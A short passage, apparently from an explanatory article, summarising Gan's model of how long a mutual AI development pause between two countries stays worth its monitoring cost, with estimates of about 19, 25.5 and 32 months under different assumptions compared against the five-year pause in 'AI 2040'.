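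An agreement between the two countries avoids this problem but becomes harder to maintain over time. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development could catch up to the most advanced AI. After two years, it could do so in under six months. The other country would have less time to respond, and both would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Matching safety research by both countries would extend this to about 25.5 months, while halving the cost of monitoring, without that research, would extend it to about 32 months. All three periods are shorter than the five-year pause in *AI 2040*.
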